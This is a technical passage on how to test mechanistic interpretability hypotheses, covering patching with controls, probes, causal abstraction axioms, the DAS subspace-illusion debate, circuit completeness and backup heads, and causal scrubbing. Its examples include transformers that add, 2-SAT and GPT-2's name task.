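The wiring and the findings together suggest that each early head classifies its own pair and that layer 1 combines the results. This is an inference from the published tables, not a conclusion that Quirke and colleagues draw. It requires layer 1 heads that ablating one node at a time did not reveal.

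The findings also leave ST's third value untested. They describe P8.L0.H1 and P9.L0.H1 as triggering on a carry, which would also be true of heads that computed SC.

### What each tool can show

An attention pattern shows where a head can get its information. In layer 0 this is close to decisive, since a head that gives the tens digits almost no weight can't pass on anything about them. It is much less informative in layer 1, where a head that attends to P10 might be copying the digit there, the carry from the units, or anything else layer 0 has added to the stream at that position. In either layer, heads that computed SA<sub>1</sub>, SC<sub>1</sub> and ST<sub>1</sub> could have identical patterns, because all three values come from the same two digits.

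PCA gives some evidence about the value itself. If a head passed on the total of a pair, as in Hypothesis 2, it should have 19 different outputs, one for each sum from 0 to 18. The three clusters in the published plots favour ST, but Quirke and colleagues coloured the points by ST value, which makes three groups easy to see. Colouring them by the sum would be a stricter check. If the points for sums of 3 and 7 overlap, the head doesn't pass on the total. Even then, PCA doesn't show whether any later node uses the result.

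A probe is a small model trained to predict a value, such as SV<sub>1</sub>, from the activations at one point in the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) repeats two standard warnings about probes. The network may not use the information that a probe finds, and the probe may have learned to compute the value itself.

Addition is especially vulnerable to the second problem, even with linear probes. Researchers often use these probes because they can only take a weighted sum of the activations, which seems too simple to reproduce the network's computation. A5 is 1 exactly when the two numbers total 100,000 or more, so if the stream at P11 held the ten digits in a simple enough form, a linear probe could weight them by place value and predict A5 without the network having computed any carries.

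Patching avoids this problem because it tests what the network does with the value, but it needs a control. In 255+145=400, the units produce a carry, and the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry reaches the hundreds. A researcher replaces the output of the heads that deliver this carry with their output on 255+144=399, where the units produce no carry. The hundreds digit should change from 4 to 3. For the control, the researcher patches in the heads' output on 256+145=401 instead, where the digits differ but the carry is the same. The hundreds digit should stay at 4. If the control patch also broke the answer, the first result might only mean that replacing the heads' output disrupts the network, even when the carry is unchanged.

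### Following the carry in 2026

In the 2026 version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez used matched controls of this kind to look for the resolved carry, SV. They acknowledge that earlier work had not confirmed it by intervention. They closely studied a six-digit adder, an eight-digit adder, and two networks of the same sizes that also subtract. They patched whole nodes and also single connections, replacing what one node sends to another without changing the first node's other effects.

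In all four networks, the early nodes compute whether each pair of digits produces a carry as soon as the pair arrives. Several heads then move carry information to the position where the network outputs an answer digit. When the researchers changed only the carry that decides a digit, only that digit changed, and the control patches did not change it. No single head was necessary. The carry came from the nodes at the end of the question, although the network also stores some of this information at the equals sign.

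The last part is a combiner, which adds the carry to the digit. When the researchers moved its carry input gradually from one value to the other, the combiner responded with a step. This held in adders of five sizes, from five to 13 digits, and in the networks that also subtract. We would expect a step from a node that treats the carry as either present or absent. The step is good evidence only if it appears in the combiner's own output, because the answer digit has to jump at some point even if the values behind it change smoothly.

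In the algorithm as Quirke and colleagues state it, every SV value is complete by the equals sign. Linear probes instead detected the resolved carry at the position where the network produces the answer digit, a delay of two tokens in the five- and six-digit networks and three in the eight-digit ones. This difference in timing doesn't change the answers.

Late combining fits the above reading of the 2024 tables better than it fits the pseudo-code, which still places SV<sub>1</sub> at P10.L0.H1 in the 2026 version. It is also unclear from the experiments whether ST has two values or three. Quirke and colleagues describe each pair's carry as binary in these patching results, which alone would not be enough for cascades, but they report three clusters in the PCA plots.

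Quirke and colleagues also report that they have not shown that any single head selects the pair that decides a carry. That pair is the units in 555+445 but the tens in 565+445, so something in the network must select the right one. They also report that in the largest networks, the activations for carry and no carry are too close together for probes to identify where the carry comes from. They rate their confidence in the connection patching and the probes as medium.

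### Agreement under every swap

Causal abstraction turns these checks into a single definition. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, it treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, one high-level and one low-level, and requires the first to be consistent with the causal structure of the second. Besides the mapping from variables to parts of the network, the hypothesis needs a rule for translating each part's activations into values of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

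1. Change a part of the network, let the network finish, and translate the outcome.
2. Make the corresponding change to the algorithm's variable, and let the algorithm finish.

Large networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so researchers usually use an approximate version that allows some disagreement. Geiger and colleagues show that many common methods, including activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis, fit within the same framework.

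A swap at P9.L0.H1 shows why this is a harder test than comparing answers. The network runs on 555+445=1000, where the tens pair is undecided, and the researcher replaces the head's output with its output on 535+415=950, where the tens pair sums to 4 and blocks any carry. The researcher supplies the correct earlier digits as before. The predicted answer depends on the hypothesis:

| What P9.L0.H1 holds | Predicted answer after the swap |
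|---|---|
| ST<sub>1</sub>, with A2 getting its carry from another head | 000000 |
| ST<sub>1</sub>, with A2 relying on this head too | 000900 |
| SC<sub>1</sub> | 001000 (no change) |

All three hypotheses predict 001000 without an intervention. After the swap, the first two predict different wrong answers, and the third predicts no change because SC is 0 for sums of both 9 and 4. The ablation results are already evidence against the second hypothesis. The swap would therefore test the third value of ST, which the published findings do not settle.

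### Agreement at every step

Researchers usually judge the result of a swap inside the network by the output. Palumbo and colleagues object that this leaves the intermediate values unchecked. Their definition, published at ICML in 2025, also requires the algorithm to agree with the network at each step.

The researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and supplies two translations for each step i: α<sub>i</sub> turns the network's activations into the algorithm's symbols, and γ<sub>i</sub> turns symbols back into activations. On input x, N<sub>i</sub>(x) is the network's activations after step i, H<sub>i</sub>(x) is the algorithm's value at the same point, and N(x) is the network's answer. The function h<sub>i</sub> is step i of the algorithm on its own, and R<sub>i</sub> is the rest of the network after step i. Each of the four axioms must hold on at least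 a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | α<sub>i</sub>(N<sub>i</sub>(x)) = H<sub>i</sub>(x) | Run both from the start to step i, and the values agree |
| Component equivalence | α<sub>i</sub>(N<sub>i</sub>(x)) = h<sub>i</sub>(α<sub>i−1</sub>(N<sub>i−1</sub>(x))) | Start step i of the algorithm from the network's own previous value, and the results agree |
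| Prefix replaceability | N(x) = R<sub>i</sub>(γ<sub>i</sub>(H<sub>i</sub>(x))) | Let the algorithm do the first i steps and the network the rest, and the answer stays the same |
| Component replaceability | N(x) = R<sub>i</sub>(γ<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>(α<sub>i−1</sub>(N<sub>i−1</sub>(x))))) | Let the algorithm do step i alone, and the answer stays the same |

The prefix axioms are included because errors accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong on 1% of inputs could make the whole sequence wrong on almost 10%, and checking the steps separately would not show this accumulated error.

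Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with two conditions joined by "or", such as "x<sub>0</sub> is true or x<sub>2</sub> is false". The network has to determine whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. Each problem had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible assignments. The network answered 99.76% of test problems correctly.

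According to their interpretation, the first layer sorts the tokens into clauses. In the second layer, each of 34 neurons responds to problems that particular choices would satisfy, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. They wrote two versions of the neurons' rules. In the simple version, a neuron is active if any choice on its list satisfies the problem. The other uses decision trees, because a neuron is sometimes less active when certain choices satisfy the problem.

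| Upper limit on the error rate ε | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Predicting the network's answer | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

A different version does better in each row. Someone who looked only at answers would choose the simple rules, which make less than a quarter as many errors there but are much worse at describing what the neurons do. A wrong prediction about one neuron often doesn't change the answer, because a single active neuron is enough for "satisfiable".

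The simple rules' low error on answers is also less impressive than it looks, since they may agree with the network mainly because they solve the problem. A standard 2-SAT solver, which is always correct, would disagree with this network on about 0.24% of problems, because the network is wrong that often.

Neither version describes the neurons exactly, though the first row is a strict measure because it counts a prediction as wrong if it misses any one of the 34 neurons. If the mistakes were independent, error rates of 0.309 and 0.182 would correspond to about 1.1% and 0.6% per neuron.

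The axioms also let the researcher choose the translations fairly freely. Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches for the first layer in 80,000 test problems when they ignored the order of the two conditions in a clause, but the error limit was 0.849 when they required the same order. Ignoring order is reasonable here because it doesn't affect the logic. To translate the neurons' states back into activations, they set each active neuron to 2, although they had counted anything above 0.5 as active. Without this increase, the error limit for replacing the first two steps rose from 0.0029 to 0.135 for the simple rules and from 0.0128 to 0.249 for the decision trees. They also checked a modular addition network, where rounding one step's values to one decimal place raised that step's error from almost nothing to 1. A report of ε therefore needs to state the translations and what counts as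 equal.

Nobody has published this test for Hypothesis 3, but we can work out its probable result at P10. The pseudo-code assigns SV<sub>1</sub> to that position, while patching showed a carry computed from the units pair alone. The two differ whenever the tens pair alone determines SV<sub>1</sub> and its value is the opposite of the units carry, which happens in 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 45% of random questions. Prefix equivalence would therefore fail badly at this step, even though the algorithm gets every answer right.

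### Patches that create their own effect

So far, each patch has replaced the whole output of a node. Researchers who study language models often patch only part of it, because one node can hold several kinds of information in different directions of its output vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the direction whose replacement changes the network's answer in the desired way.

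Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that the direction found may not be one the network uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

- The hidden units are h = (x, 0, x).
- The output is 0 × h<sub>1</sub> + 2 × h<sub>2</sub> + 1 × h<sub>3</sub> = x.

Only h<sub>3</sub> carries x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1, so that h is (1, 0, 1), and patch it from a run on 5. Replacing h<sub>3</sub> gives an output of 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> also gives 5, because h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. Variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one. Judging by the output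 alone, we could conclude that this direction carries x, although it contributes nothing on ordinary inputs.

They found a similar case in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. The measure is how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removes.

| What they patched | Preference removed |
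|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in it, found by DAS | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction connected to the output | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part | 0% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, while patching one direction inside the layer removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself. Patching a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, and 127.5% without its disconnected part, so the researchers accept this direction as one the model really uses.

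The developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the test of removing the disconnected part would also reject h<sub>3</sub>, the one unit that plainly performs the computation. The connected part of the h<sub>3</sub> direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

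This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. If we rescale it to length 1, which is what patching along a direction normally means, the output is 5 and h<sub>3</sub> passes the test. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The rescaled test still doesn't show that Makelov and colleagues' example is right, because the misleading direction passes too. This network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden units, so every connected part points the same way, and the example is too small to show whether the test works.

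Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any structure, and note that a patch can remove half of a very slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

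Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the effect of the patch is a real fact about the network. That is fair, but the effect shows what the network can do under intervention. An interpretability hypothesis describes what the network does on ordinary inputs, so a hypothesis that relies on a pathway only a patch activates has the wrong mechanism.

The same danger extends beyond directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses how common interventions put a network into states that it does not reach by itself. Even the swap at P9.L0.H1 would do this, since one head would hold a tens pair that sums to 4 while later heads read a pair that sums to 9.

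In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they could tell exactly which successful patches relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. On a task about pronouns, using a patched activation's distance from natural activations as a warning sign worked worse than guessing, because successes through the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

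Looking further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the ranges they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, this method ranked a success through that pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and task. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

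Searching for a direction makes the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kind of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful patches depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neuron activity outside its usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, DAS still found patches that worked on a grammar task when they barred it from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. About 30% of those successful patches relied on activity outside the usual range.

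## Checking that no part has been left out

All the checks so far start from a node that the hypothesis includes, so they cannot reveal a node that it omits. The sufficiency test can reveal omitted nodes because it keeps only the included ones, ablates all the others at once, and measures how much of the network's accuracy remains. Accuracy should fall if it depends on an omitted node.

### Keeping only the named nodes

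Quirke and colleagues ran this test on a five-digit adder and got the retained accuracies mentioned earlier, 0.94 with averages and 0.62 with values from other inputs. The map of this adder includes 48 of the network's 152 nodes. The network has eight more nodes than the adder in the running example because its answers begin with a plus sign, which takes an extra position. The random set that retained 0.00 accuracy also had 48 nodes.

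The comparison with a random set rules out the possibility that the network is so redundant that any third of its nodes would be enough. But even a map with several mistakes would beat a random set, which on average includes only about 15 of the map's 48 nodes. If the network needs ten particular nodes to add, a random set has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of containing all of them. A harder comparison would keep most of the map and swap a few of its nodes for others.

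Long cascades are so rare in random questions that a map missing everything needed for them could still score almost 0.99. Researchers should therefore break this score down by difficulty class too. They also need to report the map's size, because a map that included all 152 nodes would score 1.00.

A high score on this test supports the choice of nodes. The test leaves each named node's computation unchanged, so the score would be the same even if every label describing what a node does were wrong. The proposed algorithm therefore needs separate evidence.

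### Nodes that matter only as a group

The same test exposed a large gap in the maps of two networks that each add and subtract. The table shows how much accuracy the mapped nodes kept under mean ablation.

| Network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| Eight-digit | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The networks got particular digits wrong but the sign of every answer right, so they still identified the correct operation. Quirke and colleagues traced the errors to attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the network produces those digits. These heads deliver the borrow, which is subtraction's counterpart to the carry in addition.

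In 52−17=35, the units digits require a borrow, which lowers the tens digit of the answer from 4 to 3. Suppose three heads deliver the borrow and any two of them are enough. Ablating any one of them leaves the answer at 35, so a search that ablates one node at a time would leave all three off the map. The sufficiency test would then remove all three together, and the answer would become 45.

This is roughly what happened in the six-digit network, where three heads share the job. Adding back about ten of the missing nodes returned subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94. As a control, Quirke and colleagues added random nodes to the same map, and accuracy barely improved until they had added about 80. This control is much stricter than the random set of 48, because both sides of the comparison start from the same map.

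The restored heads attend to the lower digits of the question, and the borrow could be read from their combined output every time. Patching the whole group changed the answer digit every time, while a matched control patch never did. Patching any single head had almost no effect.

The eight-digit network is harder to explain because one head, rather than three, does most of the delivery. If the network relied on that head alone, ablating it should have damaged the answer and added the head to the map. Perhaps another route can replace it, but the published results don't identify one. The repairs also come from a single training run of each network.

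The mixed networks are a confirmed case of the failure suspected in the running example, where single ablations did not reveal the layer 1 heads that the wiring requires.

Testing every group of nodes would avoid the problem, but the compute needed grows quickly with the size of the groups. A network with 152 nodes has 11,476 pairs and 573,800 groups of three. The sufficiency test takes little compute and can reveal that something is missing, and the digits that fail indicate where to look for it.

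### AND-like and OR-like combinations

Whether a test can find a part depends on how the network combines that part with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of combination, named after logic gates. In an AND gate, the receiving node needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a separate amount.

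They compare two ways of intervening. Noising corrupts one part of a normal run, while denoising restores one part of a run on a corrupted input. The table shows what each reveals. Its last row matters for the mixed networks, though it is not one of their types.

| How the parts combine | Noising one part | Denoising one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both of two parts needed | Output changes | No change |
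| OR: either of two parts enough | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER: contributions add up | Output changes | Output changes |
| Majority: two of three parts enough | No change | No change |

Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR gates. If a method removes parts one after another, it discards one member of an OR pair and then must keep the other. The order of the search determines which one it keeps, which helps explain why the same method can return different circuits on different runs.

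Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising, then sort the connections by which intervention finds them. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two resulting circuits are about the same size. If one is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the other lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND or OR.

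They tested the labels on GPT-2 small with the "Mary" or "John" task by removing one or two connections into the same node. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as we would expect of redundant parts. The AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

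The borrow heads in the six-digit network do not seem to fit the OR pattern. If one head were enough to signal a borrow, patching a borrow into one head should have changed the digit, but patching single heads did almost nothing. A majority rule fits better. It would also fit the finding that the combiner responds to its carry or borrow input with a step, since the heads' contributions could add up until they cross a threshold. This is a guess from the published figures, but if it is right, neither noising nor denoising one head at a time would find the group, and researchers would have to change several heads together.

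### The tests from 2022

The formal tests for omissions come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John". The circuit it describes has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. For example, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the name that occurs twice. The researchers kept the MLP layers in place throughout, so the tests apply only to the choice of heads.

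Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and C\K for the circuit without the nodes in a set K. F measures performance with everything outside the chosen set ablated. Here F is the average score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and for the whole model it is 3.56. The three tests are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(C) − F(M)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C\K) − F(M\K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
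- **Minimality:** for every node v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit nodes for which |F(C\(K∪{v})) − F(C\K)| is large.

Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the model's behavior. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same nodes are removed from both, and minimality requires every node to make a difference in at least one situation. "Completeness" is narrower here than the completeness of a whole hypothesis, because the test does not cover what the nodes compute.

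The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 heads, whose gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was the better explanation.

There was a good reason to prefer the 26-head circuit to the 13-head one. When "Interpretability in the Wild" ablated all three name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The paper calls eight of these heads "backup name movers" and includes them in the 26-head circuit, while the 13-head circuit has none.

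Completeness is meant to catch this kind of omission, but a full test of a 26-head circuit would have to cover about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues looked for revealing subsets by drawing them at random, removing whole classes of heads, and running a greedy search, which built up a set by repeatedly adding the most damaging head from a small random selection.

With random subsets or whole classes of heads removed, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the 13-head circuit often did much worse. The 26-head circuit failed the hardest test, the greedy search, which found subsets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, close to the model's full score of 3.56. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps. The greedy subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not work out what the 26-head circuit was missing.

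The circuit passed the minimality test, though the standard was low. Every head changed performance by at least 1% of the model's score for some choice of K. For one S-inhibition head, performance fell from 1.01 to 0.24. One of the backups had a clear effect only after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and the heads that work against them, and even then performance fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

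### A backup worked by hand

An example from Niels and Iván, two participants in a research training program for AI alignment, shows how the completeness test detects a missing backup. A network has three nodes. Node A does half of the task. B1 does the other half and inhibits B2, which takes over B1's half if B1 is removed. Each half of the task is worth 0.5, so F is 1 for the whole network and 0 for no nodes.

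Take the circuit {A, B1}. It has a perfect faithfulness score, since it performs the whole task without B2. The completeness test removes each subset in turn:

| K, the nodes removed | Left in the circuit | F(C\K) | Left in the network | F(M\K) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B1 | 1 | A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | B1 | 0.5 | B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | A | 0.5 | A, B2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | None | 0 | B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

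Removing B1 damages the circuit but not the network, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B2 to the circuit removes this difference. B2 also passes the minimality test, even though removing it alone from the full network changes nothing, because the test requires only one set K for which removing B2 as well lowers performance. When K is {B1}, performance falls from 1 to 0.5.

The circuit {A, B2} fails for the same reason as {A, B1}. A circuit must therefore include both B1 and B2 to pass the test, even though normally only one of them contributes to the output.

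### Where the formal tests go wrong

Niels and Iván also constructed a network in which removing a node makes a circuit complete. Ablation here means setting a node to zero. Node A performs the task alone. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the network adds all three outputs. The constants cancel, but a circuit that includes only one of them gives the wrong answer.

The circuit made up of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers, so F is 0. With K empty, its gap from the full network is 1, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit containing only A passes, because it matches the full network whether A is kept in both or removed from both. Removing a node could therefore fix the incomplete circuit, although a person told that a circuit was incomplete would look for something to add.

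This example depends on zero ablation. Replacing a constant node with its average instead would change nothing, so the circuit with the extra node would pass. But the same problem occurs if the two nodes vary from one input to the next and always cancel, because replacing one with its average leaves the other's variation in the sum.

The network also shows that minimality results depend on the size of the parts. If a researcher counts the +1 and −1 nodes separately, the full network is minimal, because removing either one makes the answer wrong. If the researcher treats the pair as one node, the same network is not minimal, because removing the pair leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, a minimality result about the adders' whole heads and MLP layers may not hold for individual neurons.

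Niels and Iván's other objection is that the completeness test includes faithfulness. If K is empty, |F(C\K) − F(M\K)| is just |F(C) − F(M)|. A circuit that performs badly will fail both tests, and the second failure adds no information about what is missing.

One way to separate them is to compare how much performance the circuit and the network each lose when the same nodes are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that subtracts the circuit's loss from the network's. But a score based only on losses can fail to detect a missing node. In the backup example, the circuit {B1, B2} lacks node A and can do only half the task, but removing B1, B2 or both lowers the circuit's performance exactly as much as the network's, so every difference is zero. The two scores need to be reported together, because faithfulness detects the missing A and the comparison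 of losses detects a missing backup.

Chen and colleagues use "completeness" for another test, in which removing the circuit from the model should destroy performance. They point out that a circuit can pass with only one part of each AND gate, because removing that part disables the whole gate. Such a circuit would fail faithfulness, because it lacks the gate's other parts. Anyone comparing completeness scores from different papers should first check which definition each paper uses.

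### Whether idle backups belong in the explanation

Niels and Iván regard requiring a hypothesis to include backups as a design choice on which people can reasonably disagree. The argument against it is that if a hypothesis describes what a network does on ordinary inputs, and a backup does nothing on those inputs, then the backup isn't part of the explanation, much as a spare tire isn't one of the parts that make a car move.

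The search for backups also has no obvious stopping point, because removing them might bring other heads into play, and removing those might bring in more. Wang and colleagues chose their eight backups using a cutoff of 2% for the effect on the output, which they call arbitrary. The eight also behave differently from one another. Four resemble ordinary name movers, but one attends to the repeated name and pushes the output away from it.

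The case for including backups rests on Craver's point that a model of a mechanism can predict the effects of changing its parts. A hypothesis without B2 falsely predicts that ablating B1 will halve performance. This matters when trying to disable a behaviour, because removing only the parts that normally produce it may leave it almost intact.

Backups are hard to find in an undisturbed network. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part on its own can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore remove the main heads first, then look for heads whose ablation has become more damaging. In the three-node example, ablating B2 has no effect while B1 is present but causes a drop of 0.5 once B1 is gone, whereas ablating an irrelevant node would have no effect in either case.

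On the "Mary" or "John" task, they removed the three name movers and ranked the remaining 141 heads this way. A randomly chosen backup from the 2022 list ranked above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the undisturbed model. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness, measured by the comparison of losses, from 0.47 to 0.24. When eight random heads were added instead, it was about 0.50.

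A low score did not guarantee that the added heads were the right ones. Choosing heads only because they mattered a lot after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads matched the effect of ablating the documented backups less closely. The method also depends on removing enough of the main parts. With three heads under a majority rule, removing one makes the other two matter. If any one of the three can do the job alone, the researcher has to remove two before the third shows an effect.

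Gong and colleagues' figures also give reason to doubt that these backups are idle. Before the researchers removed anything, the eight documented backups together contributed 0.57 directly to the model's preference for the correct name. After the removal, the backups' contribution rose to 1.68, and the preference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Heads that contribute this much on ordinary inputs belong in the explanation even on the narrower view.

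*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight that was active all along. A counterweight opposes the signal from another part, in proportion to that signal. When an ablation removes the signal, the opposition disappears too, so performance falls less than expected. Someone who observes the counterweight only before and after the ablation can't tell it from a backup that switches on.

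To separate the two, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. They set it to a level λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the information and −1 reverses it. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. They predicted that a counterweight would follow a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ, with γ below 0.

For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the part contributes −0.5 in the normal network, which works against the correct answer. Removing the signal changes the contribution to +0.5, so the part appears to compensate for the removal, even though it follows the same rule in both cases.

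They tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. Of the 81 parts the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half steps reasonably well. On the "Mary" or "John" task, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

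The evidence is narrower than the claim, because the main experiments used one task and measured a single answer token, and the researchers selected parts whose outputs related to words for truth and falsehood. The other three heads on the name task did not follow the rule, so some parts may be real backups. But where the rule holds, the part affects ordinary answers, so the argument about idle parts no longer applies and a complete hypothesis has to include the part.

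The borrow heads in the six-digit network probably belong on its map for a similar reason. Their combined output carries the borrow in ordinary runs, so they are active even though they are redundant with each other. For a part that does nothing until another part fails, researchers can state whether the hypothesis covers ablated networks. If it does, the entry for B2 should record that B2 does the second half of the task when B1 is missing.

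## Scoring the whole hypothesis and measuring the uncertainty of the score

Each test so far checks one aspect of a hypothesis, such as the value a node holds or whether a part is missing. Causal scrubbing checks the whole hypothesis at once. It makes every kind of swap the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

### Swapping everything at once

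A hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If it assigns a value to a node, a researcher can replace the node's output with its output on any other input that gives the same value. If it treats a node as unimportant, the replacement can come from any input at all. Redwood Research combines the two in one procedure:

1. Pick a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has an assigned value, pick a random input that gives the same value as the reference input.
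3. For the nodes that feed into the current one but are unimportant under the hypothesis, pick a single random input and use their outputs on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each node from step 2, with its new input as the reference, until the procedure reaches the network's own inputs.
5. Run the network on this mixture and compare the result with the correct answer to the original reference input.
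6. Do this for many reference inputs and average the results.

For example, the hypothesis might be that the adder computes its tens digit as A1 = (SA<sub>1</sub> + SC<sub>0</sub>) mod 10, with 47+38=85 as the reference question. The tens pair sums to 7 and the units produce a carry, so A1 is 8. The procedure might take the outputs of heads H0 and H2 at P15 from 61+12, where the tens pair also sums to 7, and the output of H1 from 29+13, where the units also produce a carry. Under the hypothesis, H1 uses only the units digits, so any other digits it reads can come from another question. If the hypothesis is right, A1 is still 8 after these substitutions.

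Redwood Research replaces a node's output with the node's output on another input. Replacing it with zero or an average can activate a backup, which makes the node look unimportant. An output from another input may avoid this because the node still appears to be active.

### Loss recovered

The usual score compares three average losses:

loss recovered = (L<sub>shuffled</sub> − L<sub>scrubbed</sub>) / (L<sub>shuffled</sub> − L<sub>network</sub>) × 100%

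L<sub>network</sub> is the loss of the untouched network, L<sub>scrubbed</sub> is its loss after the swaps, and L<sub>shuffled</sub> is its loss when the researcher shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%. Redwood Research uses it to help compare hypotheses and warns that it means little as a fraction.

For A1, we can define the loss as the share of questions on which the digit is wrong. The network's loss is 0. After shuffling, the digit is right one time in ten by chance, so the loss is 0.9. If a hypothesis omits the carry and treats P15.L0.H1 as unimportant, scrubbing gives this head the carry from a random question. That carry is wrong 49.5% of the time, so the loss is 0.495 and the loss recovered is (0.9 − 0.495) / (0.9 − 0) = 45%. The hypothesis that includes the carry would score 100%.

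### The bracket checker

In 2022 Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing brackets, and its nesting depth never goes below zero. Earlier work had suggested that two heads handle the count and a third checks the depth.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
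| Two heads compare the counts, and a third checks the depth | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| Adds how an early head supplies the count | 88% |
| Adds instead that the third head checks the depth separately at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of where the early head attends | 84% |
| All the detailed claims together | 72% |

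The first revision came from looking at how one head affected the answer. The head pushed the network towards "unbalanced" on sequences that started with a closing bracket, even when the counts were equal. The 88% score would not have revealed this, because the rougher description was right on most sequences. The second revision corrected the assumption that the early head attends only to later brackets, since it also gives some attention to earlier ones.

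The zero point of the scale makes these scores look better than they are. It is the loss with shuffled labels, 4.30, which is high because the network is confident and confident wrong answers are penalised heavily. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of about 0.57 and score 87%. The final hypothesis, at 72%, left the network with a higher loss than this constant guess, and Redwood Research later agreed that it should have reported the comparison. It argued that the scrubbed network is still very confident, so its outputs probably contain useful information that would give a lower loss if they were less confident. That is reasonable, but 88% is evidently not close to a full explanation here.

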